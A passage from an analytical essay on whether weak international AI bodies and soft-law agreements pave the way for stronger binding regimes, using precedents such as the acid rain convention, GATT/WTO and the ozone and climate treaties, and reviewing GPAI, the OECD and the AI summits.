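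Diplomats, however, mostly follow instructions. A delegate who privately thinks an AI forum is enough will still argue for a treaty if instructed to. The experiments are more relevant to the ministers and legislators who decide their government's position, and to the voters they listen to.

A weak body can lower those voters' support for a treaty only if they have heard of it. Participants in an experiment read about the mild measure a minute before they answer, but most people could not name an international AI forum. If one voter in ten had heard of a body, and hearing of it lowered support for a treaty among them by 15 percentage points, overall support would fall by 1.5 points. A famous summit would have more effect than an obscure panel, but few people would remember it for long.

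Public support also matters less in treaty-making than in a referendum, because where decisions need consensus, the least willing government matters more than average opinion. In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, Chinese participants preferred national AI rules to international ones and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international rules. The Chinese and American governments, whose consent would matter most, therefore already face little public demand for international rules, so a weak body could not reduce that demand much. The risk that a weak body would crowd out public support is more serious in countries such as Britain or Germany, whose governments might lead a coalition.

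None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people see a weak measure achieve little. Participants in the carbon tax study never found out that the nudge had done so. If the public noticed this in real life, the researchers' correction suggests that support for the stronger measure would recover, but that could take years.

### How much time diplomats have

Small countries run short of diplomats. The Commonwealth provides cheap shared offices in Geneva and New York for small member states that would struggle to keep a mission there. The UN climate talks try to hold no more than six meetings at once, partly so that small delegations can keep up, but a delegation of two still misses four of the six.

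There is little direct evidence for AI. Only 96 countries attended the 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, although 166 had voted for the resolution that convened them. Some of the absent countries may have had nobody to send. Others may not have cared enough to attend, since voting for a resolution takes little effort. There seems to be no count of governments that skipped one AI meeting because they were at another, or of treaty work that stopped because its staff had gone to a forum.

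The expert group on autonomous weapons meets for about ten days a year, so a single body like it is unlikely to overburden officials. But a government that joined ten such bodies would need someone in meetings for about 100 days a year, plus preparation time, and there are far more than ten AI bodies to join. If officials are running short of time, the cause is more likely to be the number of weak institutions than the decision to start with one.

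The United States and China, the governments most able to block a strong AI agreement, have enough diplomats to staff every forum, so a shortage of diplomats explains little about their refusals. Such a shortage matters more for a treaty among willing states, like the landmine ban, which relied on many small and medium-sized countries attending a new set of meetings at short notice.

Heads of government are short of time, even in countries with large foreign ministries. A leader who attends an AI summit each year may feel no need to spend another two days on a treaty. But without the summit, the same leader might never have spent any time on AI. No one has yet found a way to measure which is more common.

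## The case that a weak body prepares a stronger one

A government may refuse international inspectors because it doubts that the danger is serious, distrusts other governments, or has nobody who knows how to run an inspection. People who favour starting with a weak body think it can change all three, so governments later accept what they would refuse today.

### How a weak start could help

States sometimes go straight to a strong agreement, but more often they first pass through what Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, call "way stations", such as non-binding declarations, vague promises and agreements among a few countries. One obstacle to going faster is that governments do not know how serious a problem is, what other states are able and willing to do, or how people at home and abroad will react. At a way station, each government commits only as far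 as it is comfortable, and learns more before deciding whether to go further.

A joint scientific study can reduce uncertainty about the problem by giving governments that disagree about the size of a danger the same figures to work from. This helps less if they agree on the facts but want different things. Repeated dealings reduce uncertainty about other states. Officials who exchange data every year learn which governments send it on time and which send inconsistent figures. They may learn that they should not trust another government, which is useful to know before they sign a treaty.

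A working body also trains staff and tests its procedures in practice. To take part, each government has to assign the work to an office at home. That office then has a budget, foreign colleagues and its own reasons to argue for more cooperation, so the increasing returns that Pierson described can favour a stronger institution as well as protect a weak one. Governments can also turn to a standing body when a disaster or an election suddenly makes them willing to act, as in Stix's point about shocks.

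Abbott and Snidal describe three pathways to stronger cooperation. Benvenisti and Hirsch summarise them, with examples, in *The Impact of International Law on International Cooperation*. In the table, "depth" means how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

| Pathway | First agreement | What grows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Binding, with many members but shallow duties | Depth | The treaties on air pollution (1979), ozone (1985) and climate (1992) |
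| Plurilateral | Binding, with deep duties but few members | Membership | The European Community |
| Soft law | Substantial commitments by many states, with little or no legal force | Legal force | Human rights, from the 1948 Universal Declaration to the 1966 covenants |

Only the soft-law pathway clearly begins with a weak institution, and even there the first agreement has substantial content, as the Universal Declaration did. None of the three pathways begins with a forum whose members promise nothing. The plurilateral pathway fits the critics' argument better, since a small group starts with strong rules and others join when they see the benefits. All the examples are successes, so they show that each pathway is possible but not how often states complete it.

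### Measuring air pollution before limiting it

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that sulphur from other countries was making Sweden's rain and lakes acid. Sweden took the matter to the OECD, where most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactive material from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

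Eleven countries then took part in an OECD study. They listed their emissions, measured sulphur in the air and on the ground, and used weather models to work out where it had come from. They put the results in tables, which became known as "blame matrices", showing how much pollution each country sent to each of the others. If a country emitted 1,000 tonnes of sulphur and the model estimated that 5 percent of it ended up in Sweden, the entry for that pair would be 50 tonnes. In 1977 the study concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country.

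That year, before any of them had agreed to cut emissions, governments on both sides of the Cold War set up a permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. UNECE (2019) traces it to the need to compare data and share experience. One of its modelling centres was in Norway and another in Moscow.

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution followed in 1979. It was legally binding, but the polluting states had refused targets. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, quotes a description of it as having "no numerical goals, limits, timetables, abatement measures or enforcement provisions". But its members agreed to keep monitoring and meeting. In 1984 they signed a protocol to pay for EMEP. A 1985 protocol required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by 30 percent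 from 1980 levels by 1993. There are now eight protocols, covering pollutants from nitrogen oxides to heavy metals.

The monitoring also allowed negotiators to write better rules. The 1985 protocol required the same percentage cut from every country, although some lakes and soils tolerate far more acid than others. In 1988 the parties decided to base further talks on "critical loads", meaning the most pollution an ecosystem can take without significant harm, and asked every country to map its own. The target in the 1994 sulphur protocol was to close 60 percent of the gap between actual pollution and the critical load. If an area received 10 units of acid and could tolerate 5, the target would be 7. Negotiators could not have set such a target in 1979, because the maps did not exist.

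Grennfelt and colleagues think it mattered that each country collected its own data, because this built national expertise and gave scientists direct contact with their own governments. That fits the idea that domestic agencies become supporters. Some of these authors helped develop the science they praise, but it is not in dispute that the measurements came first.

It is less clear that the measurements created the political will. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests, and newspapers filled with pictures of dying trees. Many of the alarms were exaggerated, but Germany and some of its neighbours acted almost at once. A group of states that wanted to move faster, the "30% Club", promised the cut in 1984 and used that promise as the basis for the protocol. At that point the convention may have helped mainly as a venue, with staff,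 data and a negotiating procedure already in place. Shared facts did not persuade Britain, Poland, Spain or the United States to join the 1985 protocol.

Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80 percent from their peak. Byrne reports doubts about how much the 1985 protocol contributed, since heavy industry was shrinking and countries were changing their energy policies for other reasons. In Eastern Europe, the large cuts came only after the communist governments fell. The United States, which was not party to the protocol, also cut its emissions by about 80 percent between 1980 and 2015, using its own Clean Air Act. The case is therefore better evidence that monitoring can lead to binding rules than it is that those rules reduced emissions.

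The convention also never became very strong. In 1994 the parties agreed to set up a committee to review compliance. After its first review, the share of required reports submitted under the nitrogen oxides protocol rose from 82 percent in 1998 to 99 percent in 2003. But the parties cannot impose penalties, and decisions against offenders use phrases such as "express disappointment". Russia, Belarus and Ukraine ratified none of the protocols drawn up after 1990.

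### From GATT to the WTO

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, cite world trade as a precedent for informal cooperation that gradually became formal. In 1947 a group of governments agreed to cut tariffs while they finished negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization. They put the cuts into effect through a provisional treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they expected the new organisation to absorb. The US Congress never approved the charter, and in 1950 the Truman administration gave up on it. GATT remained provisional until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995.

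The biggest change in 1995 was to how members settled disputes. Under GATT, a panel of experts could rule on a complaint, but the ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it, including the government that won. Decades of practice under GATT made the change easier to accept, because governments had seen how panels worked and had often let rulings against them take effect.

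Pressure from the largest economies also mattered, and the trust built up over 47 years might not have been enough without it. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and then left the old GATT, so any country that stayed behind would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. The two got around the consensus rule by founding a new organisation on terms that others could not easily refuse.

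GATT, however, was not weak in the relevant sense, because its rules were binding. Each member was legally bound not to exceed a list of tariffs, and if it broke its promises, the others could authorise the injured country to withdraw concessions in return. Erdélyi and Goldsmith explain that Abbott and Snidal, in their work on hard and soft law, judge an agreement by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much authority states delegate to a third party to interpret and apply it. GATT was highly binding and precise from the start, but its members delegated little of this authority. Its history shows that binding rules can come first and a strong organisation later, but it provides little evidence about whether a discussion forum can acquire binding rules.

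Critics could also cite GATT. Because its tariff cuts were already in effect, American exporters had less reason to fight for the International Trade Organization, and the world waited until 1995 for a replacement, the WTO. But American opponents attacked the contents of the organization's charter, so it might well have failed even without GATT. The WTO was stronger than GATT, though that strength did not last. The United States blocked appointments to its appeals body, which in December 2019 lost the quorum it needs to hear new cases. A losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing.

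### Beginning informally with AI

Erdélyi and Goldsmith, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would begin as an informal body of governments. It would bring in experts from companies and universities and issue non-binding recommendations and standards. An existing body, such as the OECD's AI observatory, could take on the role instead. They compare formal and informal arrangements on six points, and on each they favour starting informally but see reasons to formalise later.

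| Issue | Reason to start informally | Reason to become more formal |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody can foresee how AI will develop, so the terms must be flexible | Violations will be hard to detect |
| Sovereignty | AI affects national security, so states will not delegate decisions | Shifts in power will tempt states to cheat |
| Information | States guard what they know about important technologies | Checking compliance requires more sharing |
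| Cost | Quick, cheap agreements can limit harm sooner | Standard procedures save effort once states agree on aims |
| Administration | A small staff can help settle aims and membership | Binding rules need oversight and ways to settle disputes |
| Type of problem | An uncertain subject needs time and room to experiment | Shared ideas and methods can support formal rules |

They expect that strong collective oversight and enforcement will "probably be indispensable" in the long run. They also want to move quickly, because governments that write their own AI laws first will find it politically difficult to undo them. Path dependence operates inside countries too, so national rules would become entrenched while governments waited for a strong international body.

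The table gives reasons states might need a stronger body later, but not reasons they would accept one. States may guard their secrets as closely in the tenth year as in the first. Erdélyi and Goldsmith leave open whether the body should ever become formal, and point out that some informal groups, such as the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, work well as they are. They also noted in 2020 that many people had joined groups working on AI policy, but little concrete had come of it and enthusiasm in some of the groups was already falling. If members lose interest and leave, a weak body can't train them to staff a stronger one.

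Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, want to strengthen the existing regime complex instead of working towards a central body. They think an "IAEA for AI" would have a brittle mandate, because the technology changes quickly and governments disagree about what counts as harm. It would also need unprecedented powers, including access to companies' private work. They want existing bodies to align their targets, share information and settle conflicts between their rules. The OECD could supply expert advice for now, ideally at the request of the more representative G20.

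Their precedent is climate policy after Copenhagen, when attention moved from a central agreement to action by many governments, cities and companies. They think progress in one forum can continue while another is stalled, and that small successes build trust. They accept that participants can avoid responsibility or break their promises.

Roberts and colleagues argue for improving weak bodies, which only partly supports the claim that weak bodies prepare strong ones. Governments could do everything the paper recommends and still have no institution that binds or inspects anyone. One of the paper's objections to a central agency is that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. Belfield's staged plan, however, relies on the fact that only a few countries make the most advanced chips. If Belfield is right about chips, inspection is more feasible than Roberts and colleagues suppose,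 at least for the largest models.

Their comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supports an early start more directly. That panel drew on decades of international cooperation among experts, which they say AI lacks. If a trusted scientific body takes that long to prepare, governments should begin well before they need its findings. But such slow preparation may not keep up with a fast-moving technology.

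### How a strong start can lock in bad rules

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue for a framework convention on AI that would be open to all states, with protocols added later. Because its first duties would be vague, the United States and China might both join instead of leading rival systems. Those duties would normally set a minimum, so more ambitious governments could adopt stricter rules at home.

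Their argument about lock-in concerns detailed treaties. Early in a technology's life nobody knows which rules it needs, and by the time people know, it may be too widespread to control easily. Governments that rush to sign a detailed treaty under pressure may choose the wrong rules, and those rules could stay in place for decades because treaties with many members are hard to amend. A framework convention has option value because states can postpone the details until they know more, without giving up the chance to agree on them.

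A consensus rule protects whatever members agreed first, so lock-in is an argument against starting strong as well as starting weak. A framework can help because its members can write new rules without reopening it. Under the air pollution convention, the parties agreed to a crude flat cut of 30 percent in 1985 and wrote a better rule in 1994.

A framework convention achieves little if states never add protocols to it. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's observation that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and the same deadlock makes the protocols hard to negotiate. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention did, although the Montreal Protocol on ozone took effect only four months after its parent treaty. Governments may also treat the convention's minimum requirements as all they need to do. Villalobos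 and Maas worry that AI's risks could be more immediate than those of climate change, so they favour a hybrid approach, in which the framework convention includes specific duties and early verification wherever states already agree.

That concedes a good deal to the critics, since part of such a convention would be strong from the start. It also suggests that setting technical thresholds early is riskier than granting powers of verification early, so the case for waiting is better for thresholds. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could become useless if developers find another way to make models more capable, but a duty to admit inspectors would probably remain useful whatever the models looked like.

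### Which skills carry over to inspection and enforcement

The argument for a weak start assumes that people who convene meetings and give advice learn skills that inspectors and enforcers will need. Measurement is the clearest example of such a skill. EMEP's stated main objective is to give governments scientific information for developing and evaluating the protocols. To do that, its staff had to agree on methods, check that instruments in different countries gave the same readings, and keep the data in one place, all of which an inspectorate also has to do. The parties could also compare EMEP's measurements with governments' own reports.

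Some legal and administrative experience carries over too. GATT's secretariat became the WTO's, and WTO panels could draw on the many rulings that GATT panels had made. A body that only organises discussions would pass on much less, mainly its contacts and its knowledge of what each government is likely to accept.

A monitoring station can detect sulphur from another country without the polluter's permission, but AI testers cannot measure what a model can do unless someone gives them access. Years of voluntary testing may make companies more comfortable with being tested and may show governments which kinds of access are useful, but only states can make access compulsory.

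Inspectors also have to look for what someone is hiding, whereas advisers mostly work with what a willing partner shows them. Roberts and colleagues note that the IAEA gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and even two decades of checking declared sites did not prepare its inspectors to find Iraq's secret programme. An AI body that has only tested models that companies chose to submit would have even less practice at finding undisclosed ones.

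Penalties depend on what members are willing to do to one another. In trade, an injured country can raise its own tariffs. The parties to the air pollution agreement had no equivalent, and after decades of close cooperation they still relied on embarrassment. An AI agency would need its members to withhold something valuable from violators, such as chips or market access, and even skilled staff could not make them willing to do so.

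When a weak body gains power, it may lose some of the trust it has earned. A company can speak frankly to an adviser without consequences, but it will send its lawyers if the same adviser can recommend a penalty. The parties to the air pollution convention avoided much of this problem by separating advice from enforcement. EMEP's scientists continued to measure and advise, and their work was useful to a separate committee that dealt with governments that had broken the rules.

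## How often weak agreements have grown stronger

The air pollution and trade agreements both grew stronger, which is why people cite them as precedents. But we can't judge how likely such growth is without also counting the agreements that stayed as they were. Researchers have mostly counted environmental treaties, which are numerous and well documented. Almost all the agreements in their data are legally binding, so the results apply better to treaties that require little of their members than to forums that cannot make binding rules.

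### The transformational model

Abbott and Snidal's way stations help governments find out what they can safely agree to. Some scholars go further and think that taking part in an agreement changes what governments want. George Downs, a political scientist at Princeton, called this the transformational model and tested it in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998).

In this model, states join an agreement that asks almost nothing of them. They meet, exchange information and debate the problem, and gradually come to want deeper cooperation than they would have accepted at the start. Supporters of the model recommend four rules for designing such an agreement:

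- Nearly every state should belong, including those with little interest in cooperating.
- The first commitments should be soft, with few or no specific targets or deadlines.
- Decisions should need near unanimity.
- Members should deal with failures by negotiating, not by imposing penalties.

Soft commitments make it easier for states to join. Requiring near unanimity assures reluctant states that nobody will impose more on them later, and without penalties they risk little if they fall short. Supporters of this design also think penalties turn members into adversaries who stop sharing information. The UN Forum on Forests fits this design closely.

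Downs doubted that debate often changes governments' minds. The two Koreas have talked about unification, and Greece and Turkey about Cyprus, without much effect on what either side wants. Governments also get new information from sources outside an agreement, such as the press and campaigners. Downs thought prices and technology mattered more. For example, European governments found it much easier to ban oil-based drilling fluids in new offshore wells once a water-based substitute existed.

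Including everyone also means that the keener members have to wait for the most reluctant ones, and meanwhile give up whatever they could have achieved without them.

### Downs's comparison of 21 agreements

Downs and two colleagues began with fifty environmental agreements from a UN register, all in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen followed all four transformational rules when governments signed them. Another seven were what Downs called sequential agreements, which a smaller group of states started with much stronger enforcement and then opened to others.

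The researchers measured an agreement's depth by how much its members had changed their behavior, not by how much change it required. They scored each agreement by comparing what members were doing when they signed with recent published accounts of the agreement's effects.

The median sequential agreement scored 53 percent higher than the median transformational one. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The gap in scores remained after the researchers controlled for the number of members, which matters because a small group can often agree on more than a large one. The sequential agreements' membership had also grown by 308 percent on average, which would take a group of ten states to about 41. Strong enforcement had evidently not deterred new members. Downs suggested that small, strong agreements may gain members faster than broad, shallow ones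 gain depth.

The comparison includes only seven sequential agreements, so one or two that grew very fast could account for most of the 308 percent. Downs called the depth scale crude. It counts every change after signing as an effect of the agreement, so a factory that closed for lack of customers would raise the score. The scores also compare only two points in time, so they cannot show whether an agreement deepened gradually, as the model predicts, or all at once.

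Shallow starts did worse than strong ones in this sample, but about ten of the fourteen transformational agreements still achieved something.

In 2000, Downs published a longer critique with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?*

### Why deep agreements tend to have enforcement

Whether an agreement needs enforcement depends on what its members could gain by cheating. States gain nothing by ignoring shared rules for handling emergencies at sea, so those rules need no penalties. A pollution limit does need them, because each state would like the others to obey it while its own factories carry on as before. The more a state could save by breaking a rule, the larger the penalty has to be.

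If governments think this way, agreements that demand more should have stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues scored all fifty agreements on depth (how much they demand) and enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement or only non-binding arbitration, ten named a specific sanction or procedure, and five were too vague to classify. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

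This strong correlation does not prove that enforcement makes cooperation deeper. Governments that already plan to change may accept penalties because they don't expect to face them. Governments may also insist on enforcement because they mistakenly believe they need it. Downs accepted this possibility but replied that ambitious agreements with weak enforcement, such as those of eleven international fisheries commissions, had often had compliance problems.

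The correlation also comes from comparing different agreements, not from following the same agreement over time. A treaty could start with neither depth nor enforcement and acquire both. Downs knew of no data that could track this, but he thought the European Union and the world trade system had gained stronger enforcement as their members' cooperation deepened. Both started with binding rules, however.

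### How often states add to a treaty

A much larger study, *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023), shows how often treaties change at all. It covers every protocol and amendment to 371 environmental treaties that states concluded between 1945 and 2015. Some treaties appear in more than one of the first three rows of the table.

| What states had done by the end of 2015 | Treaties | Share |
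|---|---|---|
| Added a protocol | 85 | 23% |
| Amended the treaty | 75 | 20% |
| Amended a protocol | 12 | 3% |
| Any of these | 141 | 38% |
| None of these | 230 | 62% |

The 23 percent figure is the closest thing to a base rate for how often framework conventions grow, but it is a rough guide. Many of the 371 treaties were never meant to grow, and some were demanding from the start. Laurens and colleagues also counted changes without judging whether they were improvements, so some of the protocols may have added little.

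When states change an environmental treaty, they usually strengthen it. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper on 647 agreements, reports that of 183 randomly chosen amendments, 60 percent clearly improved environmental governance, another 30 percent probably did, and 2 percent weakened protection. But the agreements averaged fewer than one amendment each, and a single agreement accounted for more than an eighth of all the amendments.

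Both studies also looked for features that make growth more likely. Laurens and colleagues estimated how soon states change a treaty after signing it or last changing it, so that a treaty does not count as a failure just because it is young. States changed a treaty more often when it had well-developed institutions, such as a regular conference of its members, when its text provided for amendments, and when many new countries had joined. This gives some support to the transformational model, in which regular meetings and wide membership are central.

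But treaties also changed more often when many of the original signatories had failed to ratify them, which suggests that states were bargaining more than changing their minds. China and India, for example, refused to join the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone because it offered poorer countries no money or technology. In 1990 its members set up a fund, and both countries then joined.

The conference paper found that agreements restricting trade grew more. Each additional restriction went with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more new members. The paper suggests this is because such rules create supporters. Companies that sell cleaner products gain from the restrictions and lobby for more, while companies in countries outside the agreement lose customers and press their governments to join. That fits Downs's view that economic interests matter more than debate. However, the link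 with amendments appeared only in agreements with an amendment procedure, so supporters also seem to need a formal way to change the agreement.

The study found no clear link between enforcement mechanisms and either kind of growth, but only 32 of the 647 agreements had such a mechanism. The estimate for amendments is compatible with anything from a fall of 93 percent to a tripling, so the study doesn't settle whether enforcement hinders growth.

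### Whether aspirational goals change policy

Many weak agreements set an ambitious goal in the hope that it will influence governments. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) searched 696 environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but created no legal duty. They found 93 that relied on such goals alone. These covered eighteen subjects, eight of which were more than local problems.

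On five of the eight subjects, no costly change in policy followed the weak agreement. One was the smoke that drifts across Southeast Asia from forest and land fires. Governments there agreed in 2002 to prevent it, but Indonesia, the dominant country in the region, ratified the agreement only in 2014, and the centre meant to coordinate the work opened in 2023. The other four subjects were fisheries, desertification, plant pests, and climate change before the Paris Agreement.

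Costly change did follow in the other three, but for oil pollution from ships the goal probably did not contribute to it. Governments had developed most of the limits on discharges before they adopted the goal, and the expensive rules on tanker design came after President Carter threatened in 1977 to impose such rules on every tanker entering an American port.

That left acid rain and ozone. The acid rain goal may have had a marginal influence on Britain, and the case that the ozone goal had an influence is stronger. Benveniste and colleagues think that in both cases the goal could at most have encouraged governments that were already sympathetic and helped campaigners press hesitant ones. Governments have also adopted costly climate policies since 2015, but they could not establish how much the Paris temperature goal contributed.

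These findings suggest that declarations are a poor way to move reluctant governments. They count less against weak bodies that do research, because Benveniste and colleagues list new scientific results among the things that changed policy.

### Climate, biodiversity and ozone

The three best-known framework conventions on the environment grew stronger at very different speeds. In the table, the years in brackets show when governments adopted each text, and the last column gives the time between the convention taking effect and the later agreement taking effect.

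| Convention | In force | Later agreement | In force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (1992) | 1994 | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 2005 | 11 years |
| Climate (1992) | 1994 | Paris Agreement (2015) | 2016 | 22 years |
| Biodiversity (1992) | 1993 | Cartagena Protocol (2000) | 2003 | 10 years |
| Biodiversity (1992) | 1993 | Nagoya Protocol (2010) | 2014 | 21 years |
| Ozone (Vienna, 1985) | 1988 | Montreal Protocol (1987) | 1989 | Under 4 months |

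The last column exaggerates how fast governments acted on ozone, because they adopted the Montreal Protocol before the Vienna Convention had enough ratifications to take effect. From adoption of the convention to adoption of the first protocol, ozone took two years, climate five and biodiversity eight. Ozone was still the fastest, but only by three to six years.

The table also doesn't show whether each step made the rules stronger where it mattered. Paris was looser than Kyoto on emission targets. The biodiversity convention grew mostly in areas other than species loss, the problem people associate with it. Its Cartagena Protocol covers trade in genetically modified organisms, and its Nagoya Protocol covers how countries share the benefits of genetic resources such as medicinal plants. Neither limits habitat destruction, the main reason species disappear.

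### Why ozone was different

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and electronics. In the mid-1970s, scientists discovered that these chemicals destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and several other countries imposed bans or arranged voluntary cuts. By the time governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, some of the most important ones had already begun to act and wanted others to follow.

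Both sides in the negotiations regarded the Vienna Convention as a symbolic victory. The Montreal Protocol was much stronger. It required members to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1999, gave developing countries more time, and banned trade in CFCs with non-members.

In 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was disappearing faster and over a wider area than models had predicted. The British government had opposed a complete phase-out. Campaigners called for a boycott of spray cans in Britain, and within months the government was leading the effort for a phase-out. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

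The role of CFC substitutes is less clear. According to Downs, the big American producers had quickly developed acceptable ones, which gave them a reason to lobby for the protocol. Benveniste and colleagues dispute this, saying that DuPont, the best-known producer, had no acceptable substitute ready, and that in 1987 nobody knew what halving CFC use would cost in countries that had already given up spray cans. According to the conference paper on trade provisions, it was after the protocol that companies that had lobbied against it developed profitable substitutes and began to ask for stricter limits.

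If substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals came before binding limits, technology made a strong agreement possible. If they came afterwards, the limits created the market for them, and a weaker agreement might not have done so. In either case, the Vienna Convention deserves little credit for the result.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and governments added many more chemicals to it. But it had binding limits and trade bans from the start. Its parties could also speed up existing cuts by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, including those who voted against. Its growth is therefore better evidence for strong rules that members can tighten than for starting with a weak agreement.

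Climate negotiators had none of these advantages. Almost every industry used fossil fuels, and cutting their use would cost far more than replacing the gas in a spray can. After 1992, governments argued for more than fifteen years over how to divide the cuts, then gave up at Copenhagen.

### Hard problems and weak agreements

The contrast between ozone and climate shows why it is hard to learn much by comparing weak agreements with strong ones. Governments often choose weak agreements because a problem is expensive to solve or because powerful countries object, and the same obstacles slow down later efforts. If a weak agreement is slow to grow stronger, the cause may be those obstacles rather than the weak start.

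To see how large the distortion could be, suppose that agreements on easy problems succeed 80 percent of the time and those on hard problems 20 percent, whether they start weak or strong. Suppose also that governments usually start with strong agreements on easy problems and weak agreements on hard ones.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong start | 32 of 40 succeed | 2 of 10 succeed | 34 of 50 (68%) |
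| Weak start | 8 of 10 succeed | 8 of 40 succeed | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Agreements that start strong seem to work more than twice as well, even though we assumed that how they start makes no difference. A gap like the one Downs found could arise this way, since he controlled for the number of members but not for how hard the problem was.

Some agreements are weak because nothing stronger is needed. If members only had to settle on a common procedure, they may have changed their behaviour very little, so a depth score would make the agreement look like a failure even if it worked perfectly.

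The study of aspirational goals is biased in the other direction. Governments tend to adopt such goals when support for action is already growing, so policy may change soon afterwards whether or not the goal has any effect. Benveniste and colleagues traced each decision to account for this, and they treat their two positive cases as an upper limit.

To separate the effect of a weak start from that of a hard problem, researchers would need to compare pairs of equally hard problems where one first agreement was weaker than the other for an unrelated reason, such as the voting rules of the organisation that hosted the talks. They would also need to follow both agreements for decades and measure their depth and enforcement in the same way.

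No study seems to have done this. The closest statistical study, by Laurens and colleagues, controls for several features of the problem, but it measures how often treaties change, not whether weak ones become strong. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are an obvious pair to compare, but biological weapons are much harder to inspect for. Downs considered a similar test of enforcement, which would compare deep agreements that differed only in whether they had enforcement. He thought it could not be done on a large scale, because governments rarely make deep agreements without enforcement.

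All these studies start from agreements that exist, so even a good set of pairs would leave out cases where governments refused a weak treaty, held out for a strong one, and got no agreement. Nobody can therefore calculate from the data how often holding out ends that way.

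## What the first AI bodies show so far

International AI bodies are too new and too few to show how often such bodies grow stronger. The Global Partnership on AI began work in 2020, and the UN's scientific panel got its members only in February 2026. Their records may still contain early signs of what critics and supporters expect. The useful questions about each body are whether its mandate has changed, whether it has drawn effort away from a stronger option, whether any government has cited it as a reason to oppose a stronger one, and what capacity it has built.

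A first body can disappoint even without lock-in. Its members may change its purpose quite easily, but towards something other than safety, and it may then be a poor foundation for a stronger body.

### The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD

The panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018 became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with fourteen countries and the European Union as founding members. The United States was the last G7 country to join. It had worried that the group would favour regulation over innovation, but joined partly because it wanted democracies to counter China's influence over the technology. The Partnership's experts wrote reports on subjects such as data and the future of work, and the OECD provided the secretariat.

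In July 2024 the members of the Global Partnership on AI merged it with the OECD's AI work, forming a group of 44 members that kept the Partnership's name. The group still cannot impose binding rules or inspect anyone. But the merger came only four years after the Partnership was founded, so the first arrangement was not hard to change, and few governments had much to lose from changing it.

Canada and France had wanted a scientific panel for AI like the UN's climate panel, but eight years passed before the UN appointed one. The Partnership may have caused the delay, but a simpler explanation is that few heads of government took much interest in AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so there was little effort for the Partnership to divert.

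The OECD's principles are better evidence that soft law can prepare the way for binding law. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI has no legal force. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries signed it, and that the G20 based its own principles on it. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use definitions very close to the revised one. This is a modest contribution, but courts need a definition of AI to apply a law on it.

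The OECD also runs a reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. About twenty organisations voluntarily answered its questions in the first round in 2025. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. Three more summits followed, each with a different host and name.

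| Summit | Main result | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of advanced AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety promises by companies, and plans for a network of safety institutes | 16 companies; 10 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
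| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain |

More governments signed on as the texts required less on safety. At Bletchley, they had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski (2025) points out in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this declaration also praised AI's enormous opportunities, as nearly all such documents do. In Paris, the emphasis shifted to the opportunities. Chesterman reports that many attendees described the meeting as closer to a trade show for AI than a forum for managing it.

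The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain wanted more from the summits and was already losing patience with them.

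This is drift, and it happens easily because the summits have no charter or permanent staff and each host sets the agenda. France could prioritize investment, and India wider access to the technology, without amending anything. A later host could make safety a priority again just as easily. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

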